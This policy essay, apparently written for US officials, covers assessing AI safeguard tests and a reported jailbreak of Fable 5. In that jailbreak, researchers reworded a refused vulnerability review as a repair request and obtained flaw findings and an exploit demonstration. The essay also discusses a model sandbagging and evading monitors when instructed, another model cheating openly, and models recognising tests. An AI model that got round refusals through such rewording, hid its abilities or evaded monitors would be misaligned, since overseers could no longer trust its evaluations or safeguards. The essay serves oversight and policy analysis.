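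In a capability evaluation, the main worry is sandbagging, when a model deliberately does worse than it can. OpenAI found that Astra could do this without its monitors noticing, but OpenAI had instructed the model to evade them. The result is therefore evidence that Astra can hide its abilities when asked, and much weaker evidence that it does so without being asked.

METR was somewhat reassured by GPT-5.6 Sol's open cheating, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice worse behavior. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR would worry that it had learned to avoid detection, and doesn't think ordinary tests before release could settle whether it had. Testers would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

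An official can at least ask whether the testers checked if the model detected that it was being tested, used tasks that resemble real work, and saw behavior change when they made the test more realistic. Test awareness is probably a smaller problem for a block rate, because the classifier that blocks requests is a separate system that only has to sort them.

### What the tester can settle and what the agency must decide

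A tester can determine whether a particular attack worked, how often it worked, and what resources it took, but the agency still has to decide how much risk to accept. Two officials could agree on every number in a report and still disagree about the model because one is thinking of ordinary criminals and the other of a foreign intelligence service with plenty of experts.

The decision also depends on what the agency proposes to do. After the Zero Energy test, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said that the results did not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organization, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He still advised organizations to take unneeded systems off the internet and fix flaws within hours. That is reasonable, because the advice is worth following even if the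 test exaggerated the danger. Taking a model away from hundreds of millions of people does far more harm if the test is misleading, so an agency should want stronger evidence before it does that.

Testers sometimes compare a result with a limit someone else set. METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not meet the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement, which OpenAI wrote for its own safety framework. An agency that treated this conclusion as permission to release the model would probably not realize that it was letting OpenAI decide how much risk is acceptable.

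It helps if the official writes down her question before she sees the test result. She could ask, for example, whether two experts with 100 hours can get the model to write a working attack that other public models can't. Testers can answer that more precisely than "Are the safeguards strong?", and writing it makes her think beforehand about why she chose 100 hours.

### A checklist for the official

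Before relying on a report, she should be able to answer these questions:

1. Which version of the model and its safeguards did the testers use, and what has the developer changed since?
2. Which safeguards were on?
3. How many people tried, with what skills, for how long and with how much computing?
4. How many genuinely different attacks did they try, and how many attempts did they make in total?
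5. What did they compare the result with, and is that comparison still current?
6. How wide is the margin of error, and how did they count cheating?
7. What is the false-alarm rate?
8. Did the model show signs of recognizing the test?
9. Could the developer or anyone else have removed a conclusion before publication?

She has probably misread the report if her memo to the Secretary contains a sentence like one of these:

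- "Testers found no jailbreak, so there isn't one." They may have stopped too early or tried too few ideas.
- "The classifier is 99% effective, so an attacker has a 1% chance." That is his chance on one attempt.
- "The system flagged this customer, so he is almost certainly a hacker." Most flags may be false.
- "Astra attacks other companies 29% of the time." UK AISI got that rate in a simulation with the classifiers off.
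- "GPT-5.6 Sol can work alone for 11 hours." The figure describes how long a person would need for the task, and METR does not consider it robust.
- "The testers approved the release." They reported what they measured, and someone in the government still has to decide.

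## How to judge a report that a safeguard has failed

A careful test report gives the number of attempts and how many failed. Someone who reports a jailbreak after a model's release may have only a few successes to show, and an official has to work out how much they prove. In June 2026, people who had seen or heard about Amazon's report on Fable 5 reached opposite conclusions.

### What Amazon's researchers did

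In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Katie Moussouris gives the most detailed public description. She says the researchers worked roughly as follows.

1. They took open-source code with publicly known flaws, plus new code in which someone had deliberately planted flaws.
2. They asked Fable 5, Mythos and Opus to look for security problems. Fable 5 refused.
3. They reworded the request so that it asked for repairs instead of a review, and this time Fable 5 answered.
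4. In several manual steps, they turned the output into scripts that test the repairs.

A model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, so the rewording got Fable 5 to do much of what it had just refused to do. Kahn (2026), in *‘Fix this code’*, points out that an attacker could use the same process to spot flaws. The scripts are ambiguous too, because programmers often check a repair by running the attack against both the old version and the new one, so a good test can come close to being an attack. According to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), people familiar with Amazon's concerns said these centered on "proofs of concept", short programs that prove someone can exploit a flaw. Security teams often use such programs to understand and fix the flaw.

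The accounts differ on two details. Anthropic says that in one case the model produced code for exploiting a flaw, while Moussouris stresses the manual work. This matters because an attacker who gets a finished program needs less skill. Anthropic also said at first that the flaws it had seen were "previously known", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, but Moussouris mentions planted flaws in new code. The model can't have read about those during training, so finding them is better evidence of skill, although flaws planted for a test are often easy to find. Anthropic may have seen only part of the material when it called the flaws "previously known".

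### Why officials thought the finding was serious

David Sacks said the jailbreak got past the guardrails separating Fable from Mythos's unrestricted hacking abilities. He argued that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon is serious, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). He was right that the underlying model is powerful. Anthropic writes in its system card that Mythos 5 scores far higher than Opus 4.8 on skills such as exploit development.

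Officials also reasoned that if American researchers could jailbreak the model, foreign adversaries could too, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. That reasoning is sound, but it doesn't establish how much of Mythos an adversary would get.

One official told Axios that the administration did not regard other companies' models as national security threats because they fell short of the bar Mythos had set. By that standard, a jailbreak that gave users only what those models already offered would not be a threat either. This is a difficulty for the government's case, because it means the finding was serious only if the technique could do more than Amazon's examples showed.

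### What Anthropic's replication established

Anthropic tried the same tasks on weaker models and reported on June 30 that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model tested, including Anthropic's much weaker Haiku 4.5, could produce the one exploit demonstration. If this is accurate, Amazon's examples gave an attacker almost nothing new.

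However, two models that "could" find the same flaw may not be equally useful to an attacker. Suppose Fable 5 finds a planted flaw in 19 of 20 attempts and Haiku 4.5 finds it in only one. An attacker would much rather have Fable. Anthropic did not publish success rates, times or costs for the comparison.

The examples may also have been too easy to show what the technique unlocks, because a flaw that every model can find doesn't distinguish a strong model from a weak one. A better test would start with, say, 20 difficult flaws that Mythos finds and Opus 4.8 misses. Testers would then use Amazon's technique to try to get Fable 5 to find them. If Fable found only one, the technique would have unlocked very little, but if it found 15, the technique would have unlocked most of what the safeguards were supposed to block. Anthropic writes that the technique exposed no unique Mythos-level abilities,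 but does not describe such a test.

Anthropic calls the finding a minor jailbreak, its term for one that reaches only the probably harmless requests in its safety margin. The repairs fit this description well, but the exploit demonstration fits it less well because Anthropic, in a later post, lists exploit development among the high-risk activities it expects Fable 5 to block. So Fable may have produced something Anthropic meant to prevent, even if any attacker could have got it elsewhere.

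### Moussouris's assessment and the open letter

Moussouris does not consider the technique a bypass. She considers finding a flaw, fixing it and testing the fix to be the daily work of defenders and the most valuable thing a model can do for them. She also wrote that nobody could meaningfully fix the behavior and that trying would make the model worse at defense.

She was right about the false alarms but partly wrong about the fix, since Anthropic's own figures show its new classifier blocking the specific technique almost every time. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she adds that most organizations that need the help will never qualify for Mythos.

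Kahn reports that about 100 security professionals had signed the open letter to Lutnick by June 15. They argued that Mythos-class models are good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook who organized the letter, had also spoken with the technical staff involved. But Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read Amazon's paper, so the signatures are better evidence about what models can generally do than about this finding. The developer Simon Willison (2026) also sided with her after reading her post.

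The public case that the finding was serious comes from Sacks and unnamed officials. It is hard to conclude much from the lack of outside experts supporting them, because experts had no report to examine.

| | View of the finding | Had the report? | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Worth raising with the government; no public verdict | Wrote it | Investor in Anthropic, seller of its models and competitor |
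| Officials | Serious | Amazon shared it with some | Past disputes with Anthropic; blame if an attack followed |
| Anthropic | Minor | Yes | A product on sale and plans to list its shares |
| Moussouris | Ordinary defensive work | Yes | Chosen by Anthropic; runs a business in handling vulnerabilities |
| Signers of the letter | Not unique to Fable | Mostly no | Use such models in their work |

Having an interest in the outcome doesn't make someone's reading wrong, and Moussouris gave specific reasons that another expert could check. The administration seems to have discounted her for political reasons instead. According to Kahn, an unnamed source told Axios that officials viewed her as a "radical Democrat", and that Anthropic's decision to consult her may have made matters worse. Yet she serves on the Commerce Department's own Information Systems Technical Advisory Committee. If the department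 had named two or three reviewers before any dispute began, it would have been harder for either side to object to them.

No neutral body has published a verdict on the finding, and CAISI's favorable opinion of the safeguards is known only through Anthropic. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) describes a July test in which the nonprofit FAR.AI ran 1,500 attacks against each of four leading models. FAR.AI counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as cybersecurity. It found no universal jailbreaks for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 448 for Grok 4.5.

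This is useful independent evidence about Fable 5, but it came after Anthropic added the new classifier, and it does not address a narrow technique like Amazon's. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* also mentions a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models with a clean result, to help with cyberattacks.

### Anthropic's draft severity scale

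After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it had worked on with its Glasswing partners. The levels run from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each step to be several times more serious than the last. A scorer considers four axes:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools he already has. It scores 4, the maximum, if the output matches an expert's work or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses it. It scores less if an expert has to pick the few good answers out of many bad ones.
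- Breadth is the number of different targets or tasks the technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique. A public technique gets full marks, as does one so easy to find that it might as well be public. One that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps secret, scores 0.

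The scorer adds up the four scores and converts the total into a level. But if capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0, however broad, easy and well known the technique is. The scorer can raise the calculated level, for example if no quick fix exists or if the technique has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, but can't lower it.

The first axis depends on the tools available at the time, so Anthropic would rate a jailbreak that found Log4Shell in December 2021 as severe, but one that finds it today as CJS-0.

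### Scoring the Amazon finding twice

The same thing happens to Amazon's finding if the scorer changes the list of available tools. Anthropic's baseline includes other AI models, but a stricter official might count only conventional tools such as scanners, reasoning that the other models may need restricting too. The second column gives one plausible scoring on that basis.

| Axis | Other AI models count | Only conventional tools count |
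|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0, because weaker models did the same | Above 0. A scanner would catch the publicly known flaws but might miss planted ones, and would not write the exploit demonstration |
| Breadth | Not scored | Above 0, because the technique worked on several flaws |
| Ease of weaponization | Not scored | Middling: a simple request, then several manual steps |
| Discoverability | Not scored | High: easy to guess, and public from June 15 |
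| Result | CJS-0 | Probably low or higher, depending mostly on capability gain |

The two scorers would agree on every fact about the technique. Anthropic told officials in June that the jailbreak was relatively simple, as though that made it less worrying. But a simple technique scores higher on the last two axes of the company's own scale, so simplicity is reassuring only if the capability gain is zero.

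Anthropic's baseline is the better one for measuring uplift, because an attacker can use Kimi K2.7 whatever BIS does to American companies. A measure that ignored Kimi would exaggerate what the attacker gains from Fable. But even on that baseline, Anthropic's comparison does not fully determine the score. According to SecurityBrief UK, the draft treats a jailbreak as severe if it materially reduces the expertise, time or resources an attacker needs. If Fable did in five minutes what took Kimi a day, the gain might not be zero, and someone would have to measure it.

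The baseline can also make a jailbreak score lower because another developer's safeguards are weak. FAR.AI found a working universal jailbreak of Grok 4.5 for about $58. If a jailbroken Grok counts as an available tool, a jailbreak of Fable scores lower on any task that Grok can do. The lower score accurately measures uplift, since attackers can switch models. But every developer could then use another's failures as an excuse not to fix its own. An agency that used the scale would need a separate minimum standard for safeguards.

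### Comparison with software vulnerabilities

Anthropic compares its proposal to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate software flaws from 0 to 10. The CVSS base score depends on lasting features of a flaw, such as whether an attacker can reach it over a network, whether the attack requires a password, and how much damage it can do. The Log4Shell flaw received a 10 in 2021 and still has that score, but a model that finds it today would score zero on Anthropic's scale.

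The difference makes sense because CVSS rates the flaw in the software, while the CJS scale rates what an attacker gains from getting past a safeguard. Anyone who publishes a jailbreak score should therefore give its date and list the tools in the comparison. If BIS restricted a model because of a CJS-3 jailbreak, it would need to repeat the scoring regularly and lift the restriction once the gain had disappeared.

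A software company can often remove a flaw completely with a patch that users barely notice. Anthropic notes that jailbreaks are harder to find and patch than software flaws, and its repair of Fable 5 made the model less useful to programmers.

### The Frontier Model Forum's version

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, released the first version of a common framework for rating jailbreaks. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) compares the framework to CVSS and lists capability gain, scope and ease of deployment among its measures, so the framework appears to build on Anthropic's draft. *Explained* (Kumari) says it is meant to give companies a common method and help developers identify the vulnerabilities that need attention.

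The framework is meant to help a developer decide what to repair first, which is sensible but different from helping a government decide what to ban. The companies that wrote it also sell the models it would apply to, and have an interest in counting many tools as available. BIS could use the framework's measures but choose its own baseline and limit for action.

AI Frontiers also notes that a narrow jailbreak in a high-risk field can still be dangerous, which matters for any scale that gives points for breadth. A technique that finds one unknown flaw in the software of every hospital would score 0 for breadth on Anthropic's draft. The scorer could choose to raise the level, but the points would not require it.

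### Possible responses, from a request to a full stop

A senior White House official told Politico that the June export controls were "a last resort", as quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. There are several steps between doing nothing and taking a model offline. Each does more damage than the one before if the report is wrong, so each needs more evidence.

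1. The agency asks the developer for a fix. For this, it is enough that someone other than the reporter has repeated the technique. The agency should still ask what the fix will do to legitimate users.
2. The agency asks the developer to block more requests temporarily while its engineers work on a proper repair. The evidence should show that the technique produces something the developer meant to block. Amazon's exploit demonstration probably met this standard.
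3. The government limits the affected abilities to identified users, much as Lutnick did for Mythos 5. This calls for evidence of real uplift on hard tasks, compared with the tools available that week. Officials also need grounds for trusting the users on the list.
4. BIS requires a license for particular countries or customers. It needs intelligence or customer records suggesting that they would misuse the model, as well as evidence that the jailbreak would give them something worth having. A ban on users in China would have changed little in June, because Anthropic already blocked access from there.
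5. The government stops the model for everyone. The evidence should show a large capability gain across many tasks, a technique that attackers can easily obtain and use, and no quick repair. An attack already under way could justify a stop with less. Anthropic's own example of the most severe class is a jailbreak that someone is using to devastate power grids or banks.

The public evidence from the June finding supports the first two steps. It could have supported the third if testers had shown that the technique worked on difficult flaws. Officials may have had secret evidence for the fourth.

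An official who fears serious harm may not have time to collect the evidence for the fifth step. She could still justify a stop of, say, 72 hours if she named the test that would settle the question and let the stop lapse unless the result confirmed her fear. In the case of Amazon's report, the testers could have spent those three days trying the technique on flaws that Opus 4.8 can't find.

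## Arrangements that could supply the missing expertise

When Amazon's report on Fable 5 reached the government on June 11, BIS had the power to act but no team for testing models. CAISI, which did have testers, had no formal part in the decision. Congress or the administration could bring testing expertise into such decisions by hiring testers at BIS, requiring a CAISI finding before the Commerce Department acts, giving the decision to a specialized regulator, relying on private auditors, or accepting the results of foreign institutes. These arrangements differ in how much the testers know, whom they depend on, how fast they work, what they cost, who can check the result, and who has to answer for a mistake.

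### A testing staff inside BIS

The main frontier-AI bills now before Congress would put the testers outside BIS. The closest thing to a proposal for putting them in BIS is the ENFORCE Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in May 2024 but which never became law. It would have let BIS control exports of AI systems, which it described partly by what they could do, such as make it much easier to build a biological weapon or automate the search for software flaws. BIS could hardly have applied that description without capability evaluations, but the bill did not address who would run them.

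An in-house team would have been useful in June because Fable 5 was on public sale, so testing it required no special access from Anthropic. Until Anthropic took the model offline on the evening of June 12, two engineers with ordinary accounts and Amazon's report could have repeated Amazon's technique and given the same tasks to Opus 4.8. They might have told Lutnick within hours whether the jailbreak gave an attacker any help on those tasks that Opus 4.8 did not.

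If such a team had 30 people at $400,000 each, including equipment, it would cost $12 million a year, or about 5% of what Congress gave BIS for fiscal 2026. Hiring them would be harder than funding them, since AI companies pay far more than the government. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (U.S. Senate, 2024), a bill numbered S.5616, would have addressed this by letting a new safety office hire up to 50 people outside the normal civil-service rules and set their pay itself.

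If BIS hired its own testers, it would duplicate work at CAISI, which is in the same department, and the two would compete for the same few specialists. BIS could avoid most of the duplication with a team of four or five that reads outside reports and repeats simple attacks, leaving longer tests to CAISI. The team would still not be independent, because a tester whose boss has already told the White House that a jailbreak is serious will find it awkward to report that it is trivial. One advantage is that BIS would be responsible for both the test and the decision, so it could not blame another agency.

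### A written finding from CAISI

The Commerce Department could instead keep the decision but be required to get a written finding from CAISI first. CAISI would state which version of the model it tested, which attacks it tried, how often they worked and how certain it was. The Secretary could overrule CAISI, but only with written reasons. CAISI would then be responsible for the accuracy of its measurements, and the Secretary for the choice of limit.

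American transport law has a similar procedure. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but can't make rules. The Secretary of Transportation must reply to its recommendations within 90 days and explain any refusal. The board can't force the Secretary to agree, but Congress can read the reasons for a refusal if another accident follows.

Current proposals for AI are only a partial solution. The Federation of American Scientists suggested in October that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, to assess frontier models under the June executive order. Government agencies would still make the final decision. The Federation compares this to FedRAMP, under which federal agencies approve cloud services after an outside assessor examines them. It also wants NIST to publish criteria for "trusted partners", based on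 what an organization does. Such criteria would have made it easier to judge Lutnick's list of companies that could use Mythos 5.

The Federation concedes that an extra assessor takes time and money, but says the centers already have defense contracts, secure buildings and technical staff. This addresses the cost better than the delay, because even a well-equipped laboratory needs days to test a model properly. In an emergency the Secretary could act first, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless he had received CAISI's finding and explained his decision.

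The centers also don't depend on money from developers, because their agreements with the government restrict outside work. But the Defense Department, which sponsors several of them, was in a dispute with Anthropic when the June order came, so Anthropic might reasonably have asked for a different assessor.

Congress could also strengthen CAISI. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June, would establish the center in law and give it $300 million over three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). That is roughly seven to ten times its present budget. More money would not stop White House officials from pressuring the center, as AP's sources suggest they could. Having a named scientist sign the finding would help a little, because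 an official who disliked the result would have to persuade her to change it or overrule her in writing.

### A specialized regulator

Senators from both parties introduced S.5616 in December 2024 to create an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department, separate from BIS. It would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations that were either general-purpose or designed for work in fields such as biology and hacking. The process was as follows:

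1. The developer tells the office that it wants to release a model, runs an evaluation that the office has designed, and sends in the results.
2. The office can open a review. It has 90 days to assess the results against a standard rubric, and it can demand more material from the developer.
3. If the office finds that the developer has not done enough to reduce chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks, it can prohibit the release. It must explain why.
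4. The developer can ask for a second review or appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. Each has a limit of 90 days.

Anthropic had no comparable right to reasons or an appeal in June. The office would still have relied on the developer to run the main evaluation. The bill required the office's staff to include experts in AI, biotechnology, cybersecurity and physics, so they would at least have been able to interpret the results. It required the head of the office to have experience in national security but did not require experience in AI.

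S.5616 would also have required the office to measure uplift by comparing a model with what a person could do without any covered frontier model. Under that rule, Anthropic could not have defended Fable 5 by pointing out that GPT-5.5 found the same flaws, assuming GPT-5.5 was above the threshold of 10^26 operations. It probably could have pointed to Kimi K2.7, since no Chinese model had reached that threshold. This difference would have applied even if an attacker could use either model. The bill expired when that Congress ended in January 2025.

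In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed putting the Energy Department in charge of testing advanced AI models. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would require developers of the largest models to join a government testing program and hand over code, training data or weights on request. A developer that released a model without complying would be fined at least $1 million a day. The department's national laboratories have supercomputers, classified facilities and nuclear-weapons experts. That makes them a sensible choice for testing models for dangerous scientific knowledge, though less clearly the best judges of jailbreaks that get a model to help with hacking.

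Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the parts of the EU's AI Act that cover general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access through an API or to the source code. If it finds a serious systemic risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk or to restrict or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the EU's Court of Justice can review them.

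Unlike CAISI and UK AISI, the Commission therefore doesn't depend on a developer's goodwill for access. But it can remove a model only from the European market, and its powers are better suited to an investigation than to a decision that must be made in an afternoon. It also needs people who know what to ask for, because a legal right to the source code is of little use to an official who can't tell which part of it contains the classifier.

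A specialized regulator may also become too cautious, because it will be blamed if it approves a model that helps someone attack a hospital, but hardly anyone will notice if it delays a model that would have helped the hospital fix its software. Deadlines and appeals help because they force the regulator to defend refusals as well as approvals.

### The new bills in Congress

Congress has received several stronger proposals since the November elections. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them: the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act. All three would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, create an evaluation program and let the government block dangerous models.

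The SAFE AI Act is the only one with sponsors from both parties. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block those he considered unacceptably dangerous. Specialists would do the testing, but the decision would stay with the same official as in June. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs argues that no industry gets to police itself and that safety should not depend on a company's promise. Her Republican co-sponsor, Celeste Maloy, makes the milder case that developers should show they have "done their homework" before a model goes into wide use.

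Evaluators who spend years inside a company may come to see things its way. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a separate proposal for embedded federal examiners, cites the oversight of large banks and nuclear plants as models. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits how long a resident inspector can stay at one plant to reduce this risk. An AI regulator could do the same, though it would have only a few companies to rotate examiners between.

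Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a license before any release of an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues describe this as a formal version of the Trump administration's current approach. Schiff's bill and the FRONTIER Act both rely on private verification organizations to do the testing. The FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards.

Two other proposals would take the final decision away from the Secretary of Commerce. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting Commerce and intelligence officials. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers only incidents that happen outside red-teaming or other structured testing. It might therefore not cover the July break-in at Hugging Face, which preceded the bill by only days but began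 inside a test. It might also not cover Amazon's finding, which came from a stress test.

The law firm Baker Botts describes a bill written by Anthropic in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (Baker Botts, 2026). Under the bill, only the Commerce Department could stop a model, and only by asking a federal judge in Washington. The department would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control. Amazon's examples alone would probably not have met that standard in June, though secret intelligence might have.

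Anthropic is not a neutral author of this proposal, which would protect it from another letter like Lutnick's. A judge also knows no more about classifiers than a licensing officer does. But a hearing would let the company's experts answer the government's experts before customers lost access, and the judge would have to give reasons for the decision.

### Private auditors

Several states have chosen private auditors. Illinois's SB 315 introduces annual independent audits of developers' compliance from 2028, according to Tam's *United States*. California's SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organizations, which can assess models for safety, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations on November 18 that go further. They include mandatory outside testing at every stage of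 development and a state power to order an immediate shutdown, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

Obernolte and Trahan's June draft of a federal bill would require large developers to be audited every six months. The auditors would have full access to records, staff and systems, and developers could face penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. CAISI would certify the auditors, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). That might suit a center with a small staff, because it could supervise many tests without running them all.

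Private auditors can hire quickly and pay well, and the companies they audit, rather than taxpayers, would usually cover the cost. In Saxena (2026), *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Representative Sam Liccardo says that both large developers and safety advocates already accept third-party auditing.

However, a compliance audit differs from a safeguard test. If a developer promises 500 hours of red-teaming in its safety plan, an auditor can check the time sheets without attacking the model. An annual audit also can't keep up with safeguards that change as fast as Fable 5's did in June. A developer could pass an audit in January, replace its classifier in February, and still show BIS the clean report in November.

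The White House accord of September 29 relies on auditors, but no law backs it. Its signatories include OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight* quotes President Trump calling the agreement "morally binding". Schiff responds that competition will make voluntary promises hard to keep, since a company that slows down for safety may fall behind.

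Anthropic and OpenAI have also promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Dario Amodei made Anthropic's commitment in an essay on September 12, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would match it. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Senator Schiff (2026) calls independent monitors inside the companies one of the most promising ideas, but he wants a law to require them everywhere. Three days later, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026) and other groups made the same argument in a letter to Senate leaders, writing that voluntary commitments reach "only as far as tech companies will allow". One signer, FAR.AI, tests models and might get more work from mandatory audits.

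Supporters of voluntary commitments reply that a promise can take effect immediately, whereas Illinois's audits are more than a year away. That is fair if someone outside the company can check whether it keeps the promise. Other industries have relied for decades on tests by companies or their contractors, and two of their failures show how difficult such checking can be.

### Boeing and the 737 MAX

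The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify every new type of airliner, but it has never had enough engineers to check every part, so it lets manufacturers do much of the work. Since 2009, it has authorized a unit inside Boeing whose employees approve designs and tests on the government's behalf. The FAA decides which items to handle itself. A few dozen FAA staff supervised the unit's roughly 1,500 Boeing employees.

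Boeing equipped the 737 MAX with software called MCAS, which could automatically push the plane's nose down based on a reading from a single sensor. During development, Boeing increased how far MCAS could move the tail surface each time it activated, from 0.6 degrees to 2.5, but did not properly explain the change to the FAA engineers assessing the system's safety. Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

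In October 2019, a panel of experts from NASA and the aviation authorities of ten countries and regions reported that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's certification work on it was adequate. The House transportation committee reported in September 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an MCAS failure in a simulator and had found the result catastrophic. It also found that Boeing employees authorized to act for the FAA knew about this but did not tell the agency. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of such employees who responded said they had experienced undue pressure.

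The committee also found cases in which FAA managers had overruled the agency's own technical experts at Boeing's urging. The FAA's problem was therefore partly a lack of knowledge and partly a reluctance to listen to its own experts. Hiring testers at BIS would add knowledge but wouldn't make managers listen to them.

Congress changed the system in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve the people a manufacturer chooses to act on the FAA's behalf, and assign its own advisers to them. Manufacturers must disclose important information about systems that can move the plane without a pilot's command. For new and safety-critical features, the FAA must check the manufacturer's basic assumptions, including those about how pilots will react, before delegating certification work. The law also penalizes managers who interfere with employees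 doing the delegated work.

These changes helped only partly. In February 2024, an expert panel set up by the law reported that Boeing had reorganized its unit but that employees could still face retaliation. An embedded evaluator on an AI company's payroll would face much the same risk. An evaluator paid by someone else would be safer, though the company could still exclude them from meetings.

### The PIP breast implants

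In Europe, a company that makes a high-risk medical device chooses and pays a notified body to check it. Notified bodies are mostly private certifiers that national authorities have approved. If the device passes, the company can put the CE mark on it and sell it throughout the EU.

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made breast implants, and the German certifier TÜV Rheinland checked its quality system. The approved design used medical-grade silicone, but for years PIP filled most of its implants with a cheaper industrial gel. TÜV Rheinland visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2010, but it announced its visits, and PIP's staff hid the evidence beforehand. Inspectors from the French health regulator discovered the fraud in March 2010. Roughly 300,000 women worldwide had received PIP implants.

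In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, examine the devices or read the company's business records, but had to act if it found signs that something was wrong. A certifier that looks only at the file the company has prepared may never find such signs. TÜV Rheinland's auditors could have compared PIP's purchases of approved gel with the number of implants it sold.

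Deciding who should pay took more than a decade. German courts rejected claims against TÜV Rheinland, while a Paris appeal court found in 2021 that the company had been negligent. The EU passed stricter rules in 2017. Notified bodies must now visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years and test samples of the product. The new rules caused long delays, partly because too few notified bodies qualified, and in 2023 the EU gave manufacturers several more years to comply.

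An AI developer could deceive an auditor in a similar way, by providing a version of the model with stricter classifiers than the version its customers get. The two versions might also differ by accident, if one team updated the product and another prepared the audit. A regulator could check for differences by opening an ordinary account under another name and sending both versions the same requests.

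### What a regulator must know to supervise its testers

The FAA and the French health regulator did not need to repeat every test, but the FAA did need to recognize that a change to MCAS had made an earlier safety assessment out of date. An official who supervises tests of AI models similarly has to know which changes matter. A new color scheme for a chat window does not affect safety, but a classifier that now checks single messages instead of whole conversations may miss attacks that the old one caught.

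An export-control official who relies on an outside auditor needs the raw records and enough skill to repeat a sample of the tests. Suppose the auditor reports that all 200 attacks failed, but he misread the answers and 20 succeeded. If the official has 20 attempts picked at random and checked again, the chance of finding at least one mistake is about 89%. If only two of the 200 were wrong, the chance is about 19%. A small check will therefore probably catch frequent errors but miss rare ones. It also can't cover attacks the auditor never tried, so the official's own experts should add a few.

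Finally, bad news has to reach her without passing through the company's managers. Under Anthropic's proposed bill, outside evaluators would have to report an imminent serious danger to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. A similar duty might have helped with MCAS, where Boeing employees knew about the simulator result. Such a duty works only if the person who receives the report can tell a serious finding from an ordinary one and has the authority to act on it.

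A handful of specialists could do all this, and BIS would need them even if it never ran a full test itself. Certifying auditors saves work, but officials would still need colleagues who understand the tests to judge whether an audit is any good. Without that help, an official could only check that the auditor's license is valid.

### Accepting the results of foreign institutes

BIS could save time by accepting tests from UK AISI or a similar institute. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does something like this for medicines. Under a US–EU agreement updated in 2017, it can rely on European inspections of drug factories instead of sending its own staff. It first examined each member state's inspectors, which took until July 2019. The FDA can still inspect a factory itself if it has doubts.

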